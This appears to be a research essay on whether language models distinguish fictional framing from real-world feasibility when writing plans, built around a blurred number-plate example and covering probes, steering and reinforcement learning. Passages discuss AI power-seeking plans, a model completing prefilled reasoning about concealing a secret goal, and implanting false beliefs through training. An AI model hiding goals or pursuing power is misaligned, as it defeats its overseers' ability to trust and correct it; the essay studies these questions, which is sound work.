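# Whether language models separate fiction from real-world feasibility when they write plans

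## What it would mean to keep fiction and feasibility apart

Large language models write text by predicting how a document continues, which they learn from large collections of human writing. These collections include novels and screenplays as well as manuals, court reports and news. When a user asks a model for a plan, its steps may come from either kind of source, and some steps that always work in stories fail in the real world. Whether a plan includes such steps depends on what the model encodes about a text. It might encode that the text is fiction, and it might also encode whether an event could actually happen, which is different information.

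### A blurred number plate

Suppose someone asks a model for a plan to identify a car from a single, badly blurred frame from a street camera. In film and television, a technician typically zooms in and "enhances" the image until the plate is legible. Vision Systems Design (2017), a trade publication, calls such scenes all too common and explains that the real obstacle is the camera's insufficient resolution. According to *Enhance Button*, an entry in TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling conventions, the technician sometimes says the job is impossible and then does it anyway, explaining it with a line of invented jargon.

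The trick fails because standard software enlarges an image by computing new pixels from the ones around them. The simplest method copies the nearest pixel, while smoother methods blend the nearest four or sixteen. The enlarged picture may be easier to look at, but it contains nothing that the camera did not record. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings*, guidance from a working group on digital evidence, lists the belief that enlarging an image adds real detail as a common misconception.

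A workable plan is duller than a fictional one. The College of Policing advises British police to establish the time and place of the incident, with help from victims and witnesses, and usually to allow ten minutes either side. Investigators then look for other cameras that might cover the area, including those inside shops that point at the door, and check each recorder's clock against a reliable one. They may find a better image by following people from one camera system to the next. For vehicles, the College's *Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR)* describes using records from cameras that read plates automatically to find out which vehicles were in a given place at a given time. Pinson (2019), who drew on interviews with more than 100 people about the recordings that police collect, describes investigators piecing events together from many privately owned systems whose time stamps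 can be wrong by minutes or by years.

The film version is less absurd than it used to be, though. In *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (2025), Nascimento, Lima and colleagues tested software that had learned from many pairs of poor and good images of the same plates. A plate reader got about 2% of the poor images right as recorded, about 30% after the software had processed one image, and a little over 40% when it combined five. In *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (2026), Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues reported that the best of 99 teams read 82.13% of plates from five poor frames each, against an average of 61.3%. Such systems combine whatever traces remain with knowledge of what plates look like, but they do not recover detail that the camera missed. A Brazilian plate has only seven characters, in a fixed pattern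 of letters and digits. Where no trace remains, the software can still produce a sharp picture of the wrong thing. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) warns that detail added to faces can look convincing but not match the person.

So the example needs to specify a single frame, blurred so badly that it contains no usable trace of the characters. The "enhance" step does not work on that frame. It might work with five slightly better frames, so an idea can come from the movies and still be sound.

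A plan is feasible if someone could carry out its steps in the actual world and the steps would bring about the goal. Feasibility depends on the plan's mechanics, meaning the causal steps through which it would work, and not on its style. Wording or context that presents a text as a story, a role-play or an invention gives it a fictional frame, while wording such as "give a realistic plan" gives it a realistic one. Either frame can contain feasible or infeasible mechanics. A detective novel whose hero goes from shop to shop asking for footage has a fictional frame and feasible mechanics. A sober memo with a budget and a case number has a realistic frame, but its mechanics fail if they depend entirely on the "enhance" step, which comes from fiction. Feasibility also differs from narrative plausibility, which is how well an event fits the text around it, as the legible plate does in a thriller.

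### How a model writes a plan

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a model produces text. The model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which modify each list based on the earlier text. The list for "bat" may start with components related to both animals and sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Writing a twenty-step plan takes a few thousand repetitions.

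The main phase of training adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that came next in the training text. A legible license plate probably follows the technician's keystroke in a screenplay, but not in a police manual. A model that predicts both documents well needs some way to tell them apart, but its score at this stage depends only on predicting the next token, not directly on which procedure would find the car. Knowledge of what works can still improve its predictions, because so much writing describes real events.

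Developers then train the model to follow instructions, to produce answers that human raters prefer, and often to write out its reasoning before answering. This could favour workable plans, at least where a rater or an automatic check can tell a workable plan from one that only sounds good. It is hard to predict how far any such effect would carry over to plans that nobody checks.

### Reading and changing activations

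A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing each token. If a layer holds 4,000 numbers per token, its activations at that token are a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Many researchers who study the insides of models assume that some concepts correspond to directions. On that assumption, if $\phi$ is the direction for a concept and $h$ is the list of activations, $\phi^\top h$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for this assumption with some concepts and clear counterexamples with others, and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

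There is a simple recipe for finding a direction. Collect texts of two kinds, say workable and unworkable steps for finding a car, average the activations for each kind, and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{workable}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{unworkable})$$

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a probe that detects whether a translation model's input was English or French. The probe receives the activations from one layer and guesses the language. A training program corrects the probe after each error and continues with new inputs until the error rate settles. If the activations carried no information about the language, the error rate would stay high. The same procedure works for truth, fiction or feasibility, given enough labelled examples.

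Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions, $D$, without using labels. They approximate each set of activations $h$ by combining a few of these directions, so that $h \approx Dz$, where almost all the weights in $z$ are zero. The directions are called features, and people can often interpret them by looking at the texts that activate them. A label such as "fiction" is therefore a person's interpretation of a pattern. Barez and colleagues caution that many features may have no causal role in what the model does.

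Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, and observes how the output changes. A negative $\alpha$ shifts the activation in the opposite direction.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Even if a probe could sort workable from unworkable steps almost perfectly, that would not show that the model takes feasibility into account when it plans.

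The probe may be detecting genre rather than feasibility. If all the workable steps came from police manuals and all the unworkable ones from screenplays, it could tell them apart by genre alone. Testing it on mixed cases, such as sound police work inside a short story, would expose this mistake.

The probe may also be computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. One standard check is to train it again on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success is weak evidence about the model. A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a network with random, untrained weights and found that a linear probe could recover two hidden coordinates from it almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. They studied image models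 and a simulation, so their result is a reason to be cautious about the method but isn't direct evidence about language models.

Finally, a model may contain information about feasibility without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports cases where a probe reliably recovered a linguistic property from models that could not use that property for their task. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. A model could therefore encode the fact that a license plate can't be recovered from a single hopelessly poor frame and still write "enhance the image" in its plan.

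To find out whether a model uses information, researchers have to interfere with it. The method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) is to remove a property from the activations and watch what happens to the model's behaviour. In the simplest case, with a probe that reads a single direction $w$, this means subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

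If the model proposed image enhancement more often after the information was removed, that information had probably been making it less likely to propose the step. If nothing changed, the result would be inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information in another form elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. Steering also gives causal evidence, but steering along one direction can change several properties at once, and a direction that works on one task may have no effect on another.

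### Four separate claims

"Models can tell fiction from reality" may mean any of the following:

1. The model recognises a text as fiction.
2. The model represents whether an event is feasible.
3. The model uses its representation of feasibility when it writes a plan.
4. A realistic frame makes the model use that representation more.

Recognising fiction, representing feasibility and using that representation in a plan are separate abilities, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. A model can recognise a screenplay from its scene headings and dialogue without representing whether the events in it are feasible. It can also represent feasibility without using it in a plan. For example, a model might answer no when asked directly whether software can recover a licence plate from a single frame that lacks the necessary detail, but still include an "enhance" step when asked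 for a plan, because texts about blurred plates tend to include one.

Asking for a "realistic" plan would not improve the plans of a model that already weighs feasibility every time, but another model might weigh feasibility only when the user asks for it. That model must still represent feasibility, so claims about the effect of a realistic frame are not fully independent of claims about what the model represents. The frame could also change only the style, so that the plan gains form numbers and a timetable but still has the technician read the plate.

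The hardest case to spot is one in which asking for a realistic plan improves the plan, but the model doesn't use a representation of feasibility. The word "realistic" might only move the model from imitating screenplays to imitating police manuals, whose writers have already removed most of the steps that fail. This would be good enough for finding a car, and the plan would look the same as one based on judgement about what works. The difference would show up on goals that no manual covers.

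### Plans as samples from human writing

Seizing power may be a goal of that kind, which makes the question relevant to arguments about AI risk. The worry about power-seeking is that a capable AI system, in pursuit of some other goal, might gain and keep control over people and resources against people's will. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong, argues that the danger lies in plans themselves. If someone picked a plan at random from all writable plans, knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. One might reply that a language model does not pick plans this way. If its plans resemble human writing, and human writing about seizing power is mostly fiction, then many of its plans for seizing power would work only in a thriller. Each step of this reply is open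 to doubt. The share of fiction is an assumption, and historians have written a great deal about coups. Models that have had further training no longer simply imitate their sources, and an agent that can try a step and see it fail can try another. The essay's thought experiment also concerns only plans that succeed, so a high failure rate would make such plans rarer in a model's output but no safer. The doubt most relevant to fiction and feasibility is that asking for a realistic plan may be enough to remove the fiction, in which case the reply applies only to systems that nobody has asked to be realistic.

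## How a realistic frame could change a sampled plan

A language model that has only learned to predict text does not obey the request "give a realistic plan". It continues a document that contains those words, and the words make some kinds of document likelier than others. On the simplest account, that is all a frame does:

$$P(\text{mechanics} \mid \text{frame}) = \sum_{\text{genre}} P(\text{genre} \mid \text{frame})\; P(\text{mechanics} \mid \text{genre})$$

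The left side is the share of plans that would use certain mechanics, such as enhancing a blurred image, if a user sent the same prompt many times. $P(\text{genre} \mid \text{frame})$ is the probability, given the prompt, that the text is a screenplay, a manual or something else. $P(\text{mechanics} \mid \text{genre})$ is how often texts of that genre use those mechanics. The formula assumes that the frame affects the mechanics only through the genre.

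The idea that a model infers something about the whole document from its prompt goes back at least to 2021. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues argued that a model must infer a hidden, document-level concept to keep a long text coherent, and that the same inference lets it learn a task from a few examples.

### A worked example

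All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 90% of the texts on some subject are fiction. Fiction-derived mechanics appear in 80% of the plans in fiction and in 30% of the plans in non-fiction, because people who write non-fiction have seen films too. With no frame, the share of plans with fiction-derived mechanics is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$$

Adding a realistic frame that is five times more likely to appear in non-fiction than in fiction lowers the odds of fiction from 9:1 to 9:5, by Bayes' rule. The probability of fiction is then 64%, and the share of plans with fiction-derived mechanics falls only to 62%. A frame fifty times more likely in non-fiction would lower both percentages much further.

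| How much likelier the frame is in non-fiction | Odds of fiction | Probability of fiction | Plans with fiction-derived mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frame | 9:1 | 90% | 75% |
| 5 times | 9:5 | 64% | 62% |
| 50 times | 9:50 | 15% | 38% |
| 1,000 times | 9:1,000 | 0.9% | 30% |

If a realistic frame only chooses between fiction and non-fiction, it can't push the share of plans that use fiction-derived mechanics below 30%, the rate in non-fiction. A clearly lower share would mean the frame was doing something else, perhaps making the model weigh whether the steps would work. This would be a useful test, but it depends on how finely one divides the genres, since non-fiction includes both police manuals and true-crime blogs. If only 5% of plans in manuals used fiction-derived mechanics, a frame that picked out manuals could lower the share to 5% without the model representing feasibility.

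The formula needs fiction's share of texts on the plan's own subject, which is presumably tiny for tax returns and large for bank heists. The 90% could therefore be right even though little of the web is fiction. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted a web corpus by format and classified 1.9% of it as creative writing, compared with 6.6% as nonfiction writing.

Dividing texts into two genres is also crude. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scored web texts on traits such as conflict and point of view, treating narrative as a matter of how a text is written rather than what it is about. Scores within a single format varied almost as much as scores across the whole corpus (the standard deviation was 0.89 times as large). So a prompt that reliably produces a report instead of a story may still produce a report written like a story.

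### Why "realistic" may be weak evidence

A phrase shifts the odds according to how much more common it is in one genre than in the other. Publishers advertise thrillers as realistic, and role-play prompts often include instructions to keep things realistic, but the word has little use in a police manual describing its own procedure. Adding "realistic" to a prompt could therefore even make fiction more likely. If the word were twice as common in fiction, the odds in the example would rise to 18:1 and the share of plans with fiction-derived mechanics to 77%.

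*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) works through this problem for models much better at prediction than those of the time. It treats a language model as predicting what a set of "cameras" will show, where the cameras are whatever process collects text from the world for training. A prompt conditions the model on those words having turned up somewhere. So a user can condition the model only on observations, such as a document containing the claim that a plan works, and never directly on the fact that the plan works.

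Hubinger and colleagues give an example about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it began by explaining that no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what such an article would contain. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, naming a research organisation, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. They point out that this shows only that the model was now predicting an article that claims to have a solution, which might not be the model's best attempt at one. A request for a realistic plan has the same weakness, because the model can satisfy it with a plan that is merely described as realistic.

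They also discuss fiction directly, noting that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious book or of an April Fools' post. They suggest adding observations that the post stays up for several days, none of them April 1st, that reliable news outlets cover it, and that researchers sign statements that the solution is valid. It would be better still for developers to label every training text with its date and web address, so that a user could specify a reliable source. Someone could fake a label too, but it would probably favour non-fiction far more strongly than an adjective does. They expect the problem to be minor in the long run.

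That seems right for finding a car, because the training text contains many real documents that match the extra cues. It is less clear for goals that nobody has achieved. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if the observations are unlikely enough, the model may treat them as a prompt someone wrote rather than a record of real events. In their informal tests, GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022. The results were inconsistent (GPT-3.5 might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100), and they only weakly concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. Still, the tests suggest that a realistic frame could make a plan read more like fiction. An elaborate dossier on an event that has never happened resembles a dossier in a novel more than a real one, and each added detail may strengthen the resemblance.

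### Prompting and steering as the same kind of update

Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum. The log-odds of a genre after the prompt are its log-odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence in the prompt, and separate cues each add a term if they are independent within each genre. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed that steering simply adds one more term:

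$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is a concept, such as a persona the model might adopt, and $c'$ is everything else. The prompt $x$ contains $N$ examples of the persona, $m$ is the strength of the steering, and $b$ is the log-odds of $c$ with no examples and no steering. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the model's behaviour. The exponent makes each new example count for less than the last. On this reading, examples in the prompt are evidence, while steering changes the model's prior, which is how likely the concept was before any evidence.

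To test the formula, they showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a particular persona, such as a psychopath, would. They then steered the model towards or away from the persona by various amounts and measured the probability that its next answer would fit the persona. The steering direction was the difference between two average activations, as in the recipe described earlier. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour across five personas.

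If frames work like this, their effect should depend heavily on the starting odds. The fivefold frame in the worked example took the probability of fiction from 90% to 64%. On a subject where 99.9% of texts were fiction, the same frame would take it to 99.5%, a change too small to notice. When the odds are near even, a small extra cue can make most of the plans realistic. So someone who tries one phrase on one subject and sees no change has learned little about the phrase. If near-synonyms behave like repeated examples, "realistic, practical and feasible" will have less than three times the effect of "realistic", though the experiment did not test that.

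Bigelow and colleagues tested yes-or-no questions about personality, so their results may not carry over to plans. They also looked at one concept at a time, and only in models of modest size. Steering had no clear effect on one of these models, Phi-4-mini, and where it did work, it typically worked in only one layer or a few. Their derivation also assumes that directions for different concepts barely overlap, which is not always true. *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracked what models infer while reading stories, found that steering towards sadness also changed how strongly a model inferred anger. Steering from fiction towards non-fiction could likewise change other things about a plan, such as how cautious it is. Openly labelled fiction may also be an unusually easy case. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues,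 2026) found that a story framed as science fiction shifted a model's internal representations much less than role-play conversations did.

### Assistants are not plain samplers

The model discussed so far only predicts text, but the assistants that people ask for plans have had further training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Such a model no longer reproduces the mixture of genres in the text it was first trained on, so the formula may no longer apply.

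Part of it does, at least in theory. Developers commonly penalise the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible result of such training is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the original probability of a text $x$, $r(x)$ is its score, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The original model is the prior and the score acts as evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for the sequences of steps that an agent takes.

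If raters dislike film tricks enough to multiply the relative weight of plans without them by ten, the odds in the invented 75% example go from 75:25 to 75:250. The share of plans with fiction-derived mechanics then drops to 23%, below the floor of 30%, without any realistic frame. If raters instead cannot tell a film trick from sound police work and score only clarity and tone, the share stays at 75% as long as both kinds of plan score equally well. The original mixture should therefore change least on subjects where the scores don't reflect the mechanics. Plans for seizing power are probably among them, since nobody can score those by trying them out.

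Korbak and colleagues show that training for score alone, without the penalty, ends with all the probability on the highest-scoring texts, however rare they were before. Actual training lies somewhere between these two cases. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that training on human ratings yields a predictor conditioned on something, rather than an agent that pursues high scores. They note that models trained this way get stuck on a narrow range of answers in a way the theory does not predict. They add that a score does not determine which condition the model learns. High ratings for realistic plans fit "this plan would work" and "this plan would impress a rater" about equally well.

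There is some direct evidence that details from stories can still surface in a model after the later training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that this training mostly selects and refines a character the model already learned to write, although they think strictly equating fine-tuning with conditioning is somewhat too strong. In one example, they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with making paperclips, a stock goal in stories of AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that anything in the later training encouraged that goal. We can't tell from one prompted completion how often this happens.

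Work on mathematics, coding and search gives a better idea of how much reinforcement learning adds. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a model before and after reinforcement learning, and sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy missing from the 16 earlier ones, though 16 samples would miss many rare strategies. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that search for information, where training shifted probability towards existing strategies that led to correct answers. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model quickly learned whether to reason forward or backward on each problem, which it could do well because its earlier training data contained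 both kinds of reasoning.

The best evidence against treating a model as a mixture of genres comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They trained a small model to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved no problem in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it reliably found solutions within 16 attempts, because it had learned to compress several rules into one valid step. It built these steps from rules it already knew, but they were not rare texts that training had made more likely, so a mixture of genres would not predict them.

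An assistant with enough training of this kind could write plans whose mechanics don't come from any genre. This seems most likely where a program can check the result, as in software. It is hard to say how far the habit would spread to other subjects, since Cheng and colleagues gave two models identical mathematics training and found that on many tasks outside mathematics one improved while the other got worse. The genre formula is therefore best treated as describing what a model falls back on where its later training did not cover mechanics. Where that training did cover mechanics, a frame can still matter, but more as an instruction the model has learned to follow than as a clue about genre.

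### Style, mechanics and success

A realistic frame may change a plan's style, its mechanics, or its chance of success when someone carries it out. In the example of the blurred number plate, a change of style alone keeps the "enhance" step, while a change of mechanics replaces it with a search for other cameras. A plan with realistic mechanics can still fail, for example if the investigator relies on a recorder whose clock is wrong and searches the wrong hour of footage.

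Cheng and colleagues make a similar cut in their theory, where a model first picks a strategy and then executes it. For plans, this gives

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{frame}) = \sum_{\text{mechanics}} P(\text{mechanics} \mid \text{frame})\; P(\text{success} \mid \text{mechanics}, \text{frame})$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that plans with fiction-derived mechanics succeed 10% of the time and other plans 50%. With no frame, 20% of all plans succeed. The fiftyfold frame raises this to 35% through better mechanics alone. But if the frame also made plans so vague that the success rate of the other plans fell from 50% to 26%, overall success would return to 20%, even though far fewer plans used fiction-derived mechanics.

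Style is the easiest of the three to change and can be mistaken for the other two. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a short run of training on mathematics mostly taught a model to format its answers as the scoring program required. A much longer run also raised accuracy from 30% to about 41% under a lenient score. A person who grades plans by reading them could also mistake style for quality, because a timetable and a sober tone look like signs of a workable plan. Reducing each plan to a bare list of steps would remove most of the style. Measuring success requires a trial, or at least a good simulation of one. Counting the steps that come from films wouldn't measure it, because some of those steps work. For example, if five slightly better images of the plate were available, a frame that removed the "enhance" step could make the plan worse.

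## How models register that something is fictional

A realistic frame can move a model from fiction to non-fiction only if the model registers a difference between them. Researchers have looked for that difference mostly in single sentences or single names, such as Hogwarts, which are very different from plans but easier to control. Models handle fictional names from famous stories differently from names that someone has just made up.

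### Bikini Bottom and Norminsk

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases in sixteen open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters. It used short statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Some were true ("The city of Surat is located in India") and some were false. Others came from fiction the models had probably read about, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". The rest used names a program had made up, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

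The researchers first measured the distances between these kinds of statement in the models' activations. In fourteen of the sixteen models, statements about famous fiction were clearly separate from the rest, while the invented statements were close to the true and false ones. In the other two, both versions of Gemma-2-9b, all the statements were close together. So most of these models represent Norminsk more like a real city than they do Bikini Bottom, at least in the layer the researchers examined. They chose that layer because true statements were easiest to separate there.

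They then tested how stable the boundary around "true" was. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, including random numbers with the same statistics as real activations. Next they trained a second probe on the same activations, but with the invented statements relabelled as true. Finally they ran both probes on true statements that neither had seen. A retraction is a true statement that the first probe accepts and the second rejects:

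$$\text{retractions} = \{\, s \text{ true} : g_0(s) = \text{true},\; g_1(s) = \text{not true} \,\}$$

where $g_0$ is the first probe and $g_1$ the second. The model itself never changes. A retraction means that the boundary, in moving to take in the invented statements, cut off a true one, which is likely if invented statements lie mixed in with true and false ones alike. The researchers repeated the procedure with famous fiction relabelled as true, and again with the random numbers.

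They also ran a version without probes, in which they put 100 invented or fictional statements into the prompt and asked the model whether a true statement was true, false or neither. Here a retraction is a true statement that the model calls true without the added statements but not with them. The table gives retractions as a share of all true test statements, pooled over the sixteen models.

| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, famous fiction | Probe, random numbers | Answers, invented | Answers, famous fiction |
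|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Drugs | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Invented statements caused more retractions than famous fiction in every comparison, but some of the comparisons are weak. For cities, random numbers damaged the probe almost as much as invented statements did. For words, there were 3,500 invented statements and only about 2,500 true ones, so the second probe learned "true" mostly from invented ones. The drug comparison is the most convincing, because the numbers of invented and fictional statements were similar (1,000 and 804) and the invented ones still caused seven times as many retractions.

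The result also depends on the probe. Dies and colleagues used one that treats "true", "false" and "neither" as separate directions. When they switched to a simpler probe, which subtracts the average false statement from the average true one, the order reversed. Famous fiction caused retractions of 16.8% to 46.7%, while invented statements caused at most 3.0%. Dies and colleagues attribute the reversal to the simpler probe's reliance on averages, because relabelling a distant group of points moves an average a long way. That explanation seems right, and it fits with famous fiction being far from everything else. But because the order depends on the probe, the evidence for that distance is stronger than the evidence for stability.

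The gaps in the models' answers are fairly small. The researchers compared adding 100 statements with adding none, so it is hard to say how much of the effect any 100 strange sentences would have produced.

### A plan that nobody has written before

Dies and colleagues did not test plans, so the following is an inference. A newly written plan has no famous source. Suppose a model writes that an analyst at a made-up agency should run the blurred frame through a made-up program and read off the license plate. The trick comes from television, but no film contains this agency or program. Their names, like Norminsk, look real, but the model has read nothing about them. If models handle plans the way they handle the statements in the study, the plan's representation would lie among those of factual texts, and a probe that reliably identifies Hogwarts as fictional could miss it.

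One objection is that a model may associate zooming in and "enhancing" with crime dramas so strongly that it registers the step as fictional whatever the program is called. The study tested names rather than plot devices, so it can't settle this.

A plan may also contain no unfamiliar names. "Enlarge the image until the plate is legible" uses only ordinary words, so there is no name for the model to recognise. The problem is that the step wouldn't work, and a model could register that only by representing feasibility.

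### Asking whether a thing is real

Another approach is to ask the model. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, questions such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional?" and wrote the first two words of its reply, "It is". They then read off the probabilities of the next word:

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

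Here $e$ is the thing named in the question, and $p(e)$ is averaged over three wordings of the question and three system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message).

The test paired each of 24 famous fictional things and 24 invented ones with a real thing of the same type. For example, it paired the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, with Toyota, Princess Peach with Princess Diana, and the invented mineral "orrenite" with olivine. Sutradhar and Roger define separation as the average $p(e)$ of the real things minus that of the unreal ones, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

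The original model reached 0.992 for famous fiction and 0.938 for inventions. It gave the inventions an average probability of only 0.8% of being real. The second figure is lower mainly because the model was less sure of the real things in that set, at 94.6%, perhaps because they included obscure ones such as the town of Ravenglass and the fossa, a Madagascan carnivore.

This result may be compatible with the finding that invented statements lie close to factual ones, because a model can read a statement about Norminsk without being asked whether Norminsk exists. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who devised the completion test, report figures for both situations from Qwen3-14B in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. In the completion test, the model's average probabilities for real and invented things differed by 87 percentage points. When they trained probes on ordinary true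 and false statements and applied them to statements that various things exist, the difference was only 30 points, with real things at about 76% and invented ones at about 45%. A model may therefore be able to call something fictional when asked without registering it nearly as sharply while reading or writing about it. If so, asking a model about each step of a plan separately would be more informative than the plan itself.

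The scores are near-perfect partly because the researchers selected questions that worked. Nutter and colleagues tried fifteen wordings and kept the seven that separated real from unreal things by more than 50 points. "Is it real or imaginary?" did very well. Asking whether something was "from fiction, or from the real world" gave a separation of about 5 points, and the opening "In truth, it is" gave none. Some of these wordings probably failed more because of how the sentence would normally continue than because the model can't distinguish real from unreal things. Nutter and colleagues also dropped five names that one of their models misjudged, four of which were fictional. Sutradhar and Roger used one of the seven wordings and two close variants of it.

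For four of the seven wordings on Qwen3-14B, the test compared two unlikely continuations, because the two answer words together typically had less than a 5% chance of coming next. Nutter and colleagues checked the results by letting the models finish their replies and having another model judge them. The two methods agreed closely (a correlation of 0.974), and judging the finished replies separated real from unreal things even better.

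### What training does to the answers

Sutradhar and Roger gave the test to models they had trained to believe false facts. The usual method is to train a model on thousands of fake articles and textbook passages that take a false fact for granted. The researchers made 25 models this way, one for each false fact. They also trained a single model on documents about many different facts, stating each document's fact before it in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would believe whatever fact appeared there.

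| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, inventions | Probability that inventions are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.8% |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25) | 0.925 | 0.620 | 34.3% |
| Trained on many facts, each marked in the prompt | 0.985 | 0.842 | 11.6% |

Training on one false fact made the models much more willing to accept invented things they had never seen. Their acceptance of famous fiction barely changed, and their confidence in real things stayed about the same. The probing study, which used a quite different method, also found famous fiction more stable than unfamiliar invented things.

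But heavier training can make models more likely to treat famous fiction as real. Nutter and colleagues trained models on fake documents that described an AI system with an unusual habit, such as promoting animal welfare. Afterwards, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, and the Tyrell Corporation 53%, up from 3%. On average, it gave famous fiction 52% and inventions 59%. In Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, the training affected inventions more than famous fiction. When the researchers judged finished replies, the trained models treated inventions as real 65% of the time and famous fiction 18% of the time.

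Much of the damage seems to depend on when the training happens. Nutter and colleagues also trained the earlier version of Qwen3-14B, before it had learned to act as an assistant, and added the resulting change in its weights to the finished assistant. The probability the model assigned to Harry Potter being real then rose only to 25%. Putting a tag at the start of every fake document also helped. It cut the average for inventions from 59% to 28% even when the researchers trained the finished assistant. Training on other subjects can therefore weaken a model's ability to answer "fictional", but simple precautions can preserve much of that ability.

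### Recognising a name

A model might answer "fictional" only because it has no information about a name. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B, a small model, 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real things. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. One component of the model also separated them perfectly, but it distinguished obscure real things, such as Nauru, from common ones almost as well. Given one obscure and one common thing picked at random, it ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. This component was therefore tracking how much information the model had about a thing, not whether the thing existed.

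Some of this information is present before the model processes the token. Each token starts as a fixed list of numbers, or vector, whose magnitude was enough to sort fake from real names with 83% accuracy. Similarly, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) describes its internal measure as tracking familiarity rather than truth, and *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that models recognise a thing long before they have reliable facts about it.

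Models may have no separate internal signal for "this does not exist." *Contrastive Projection* (2026) examined the later layers of Phi-2, a small model, as it stated the heights of mountains. Geographical words appeared for Mount Cook, which is real, but only plausible numbers appeared for the invented Mount Silverhorn. Phi-2 still gave a height for Mount Silverhorn about as confidently. The difference was that it recalled no facts about the invented mountain, although the method could have missed a weak signal.

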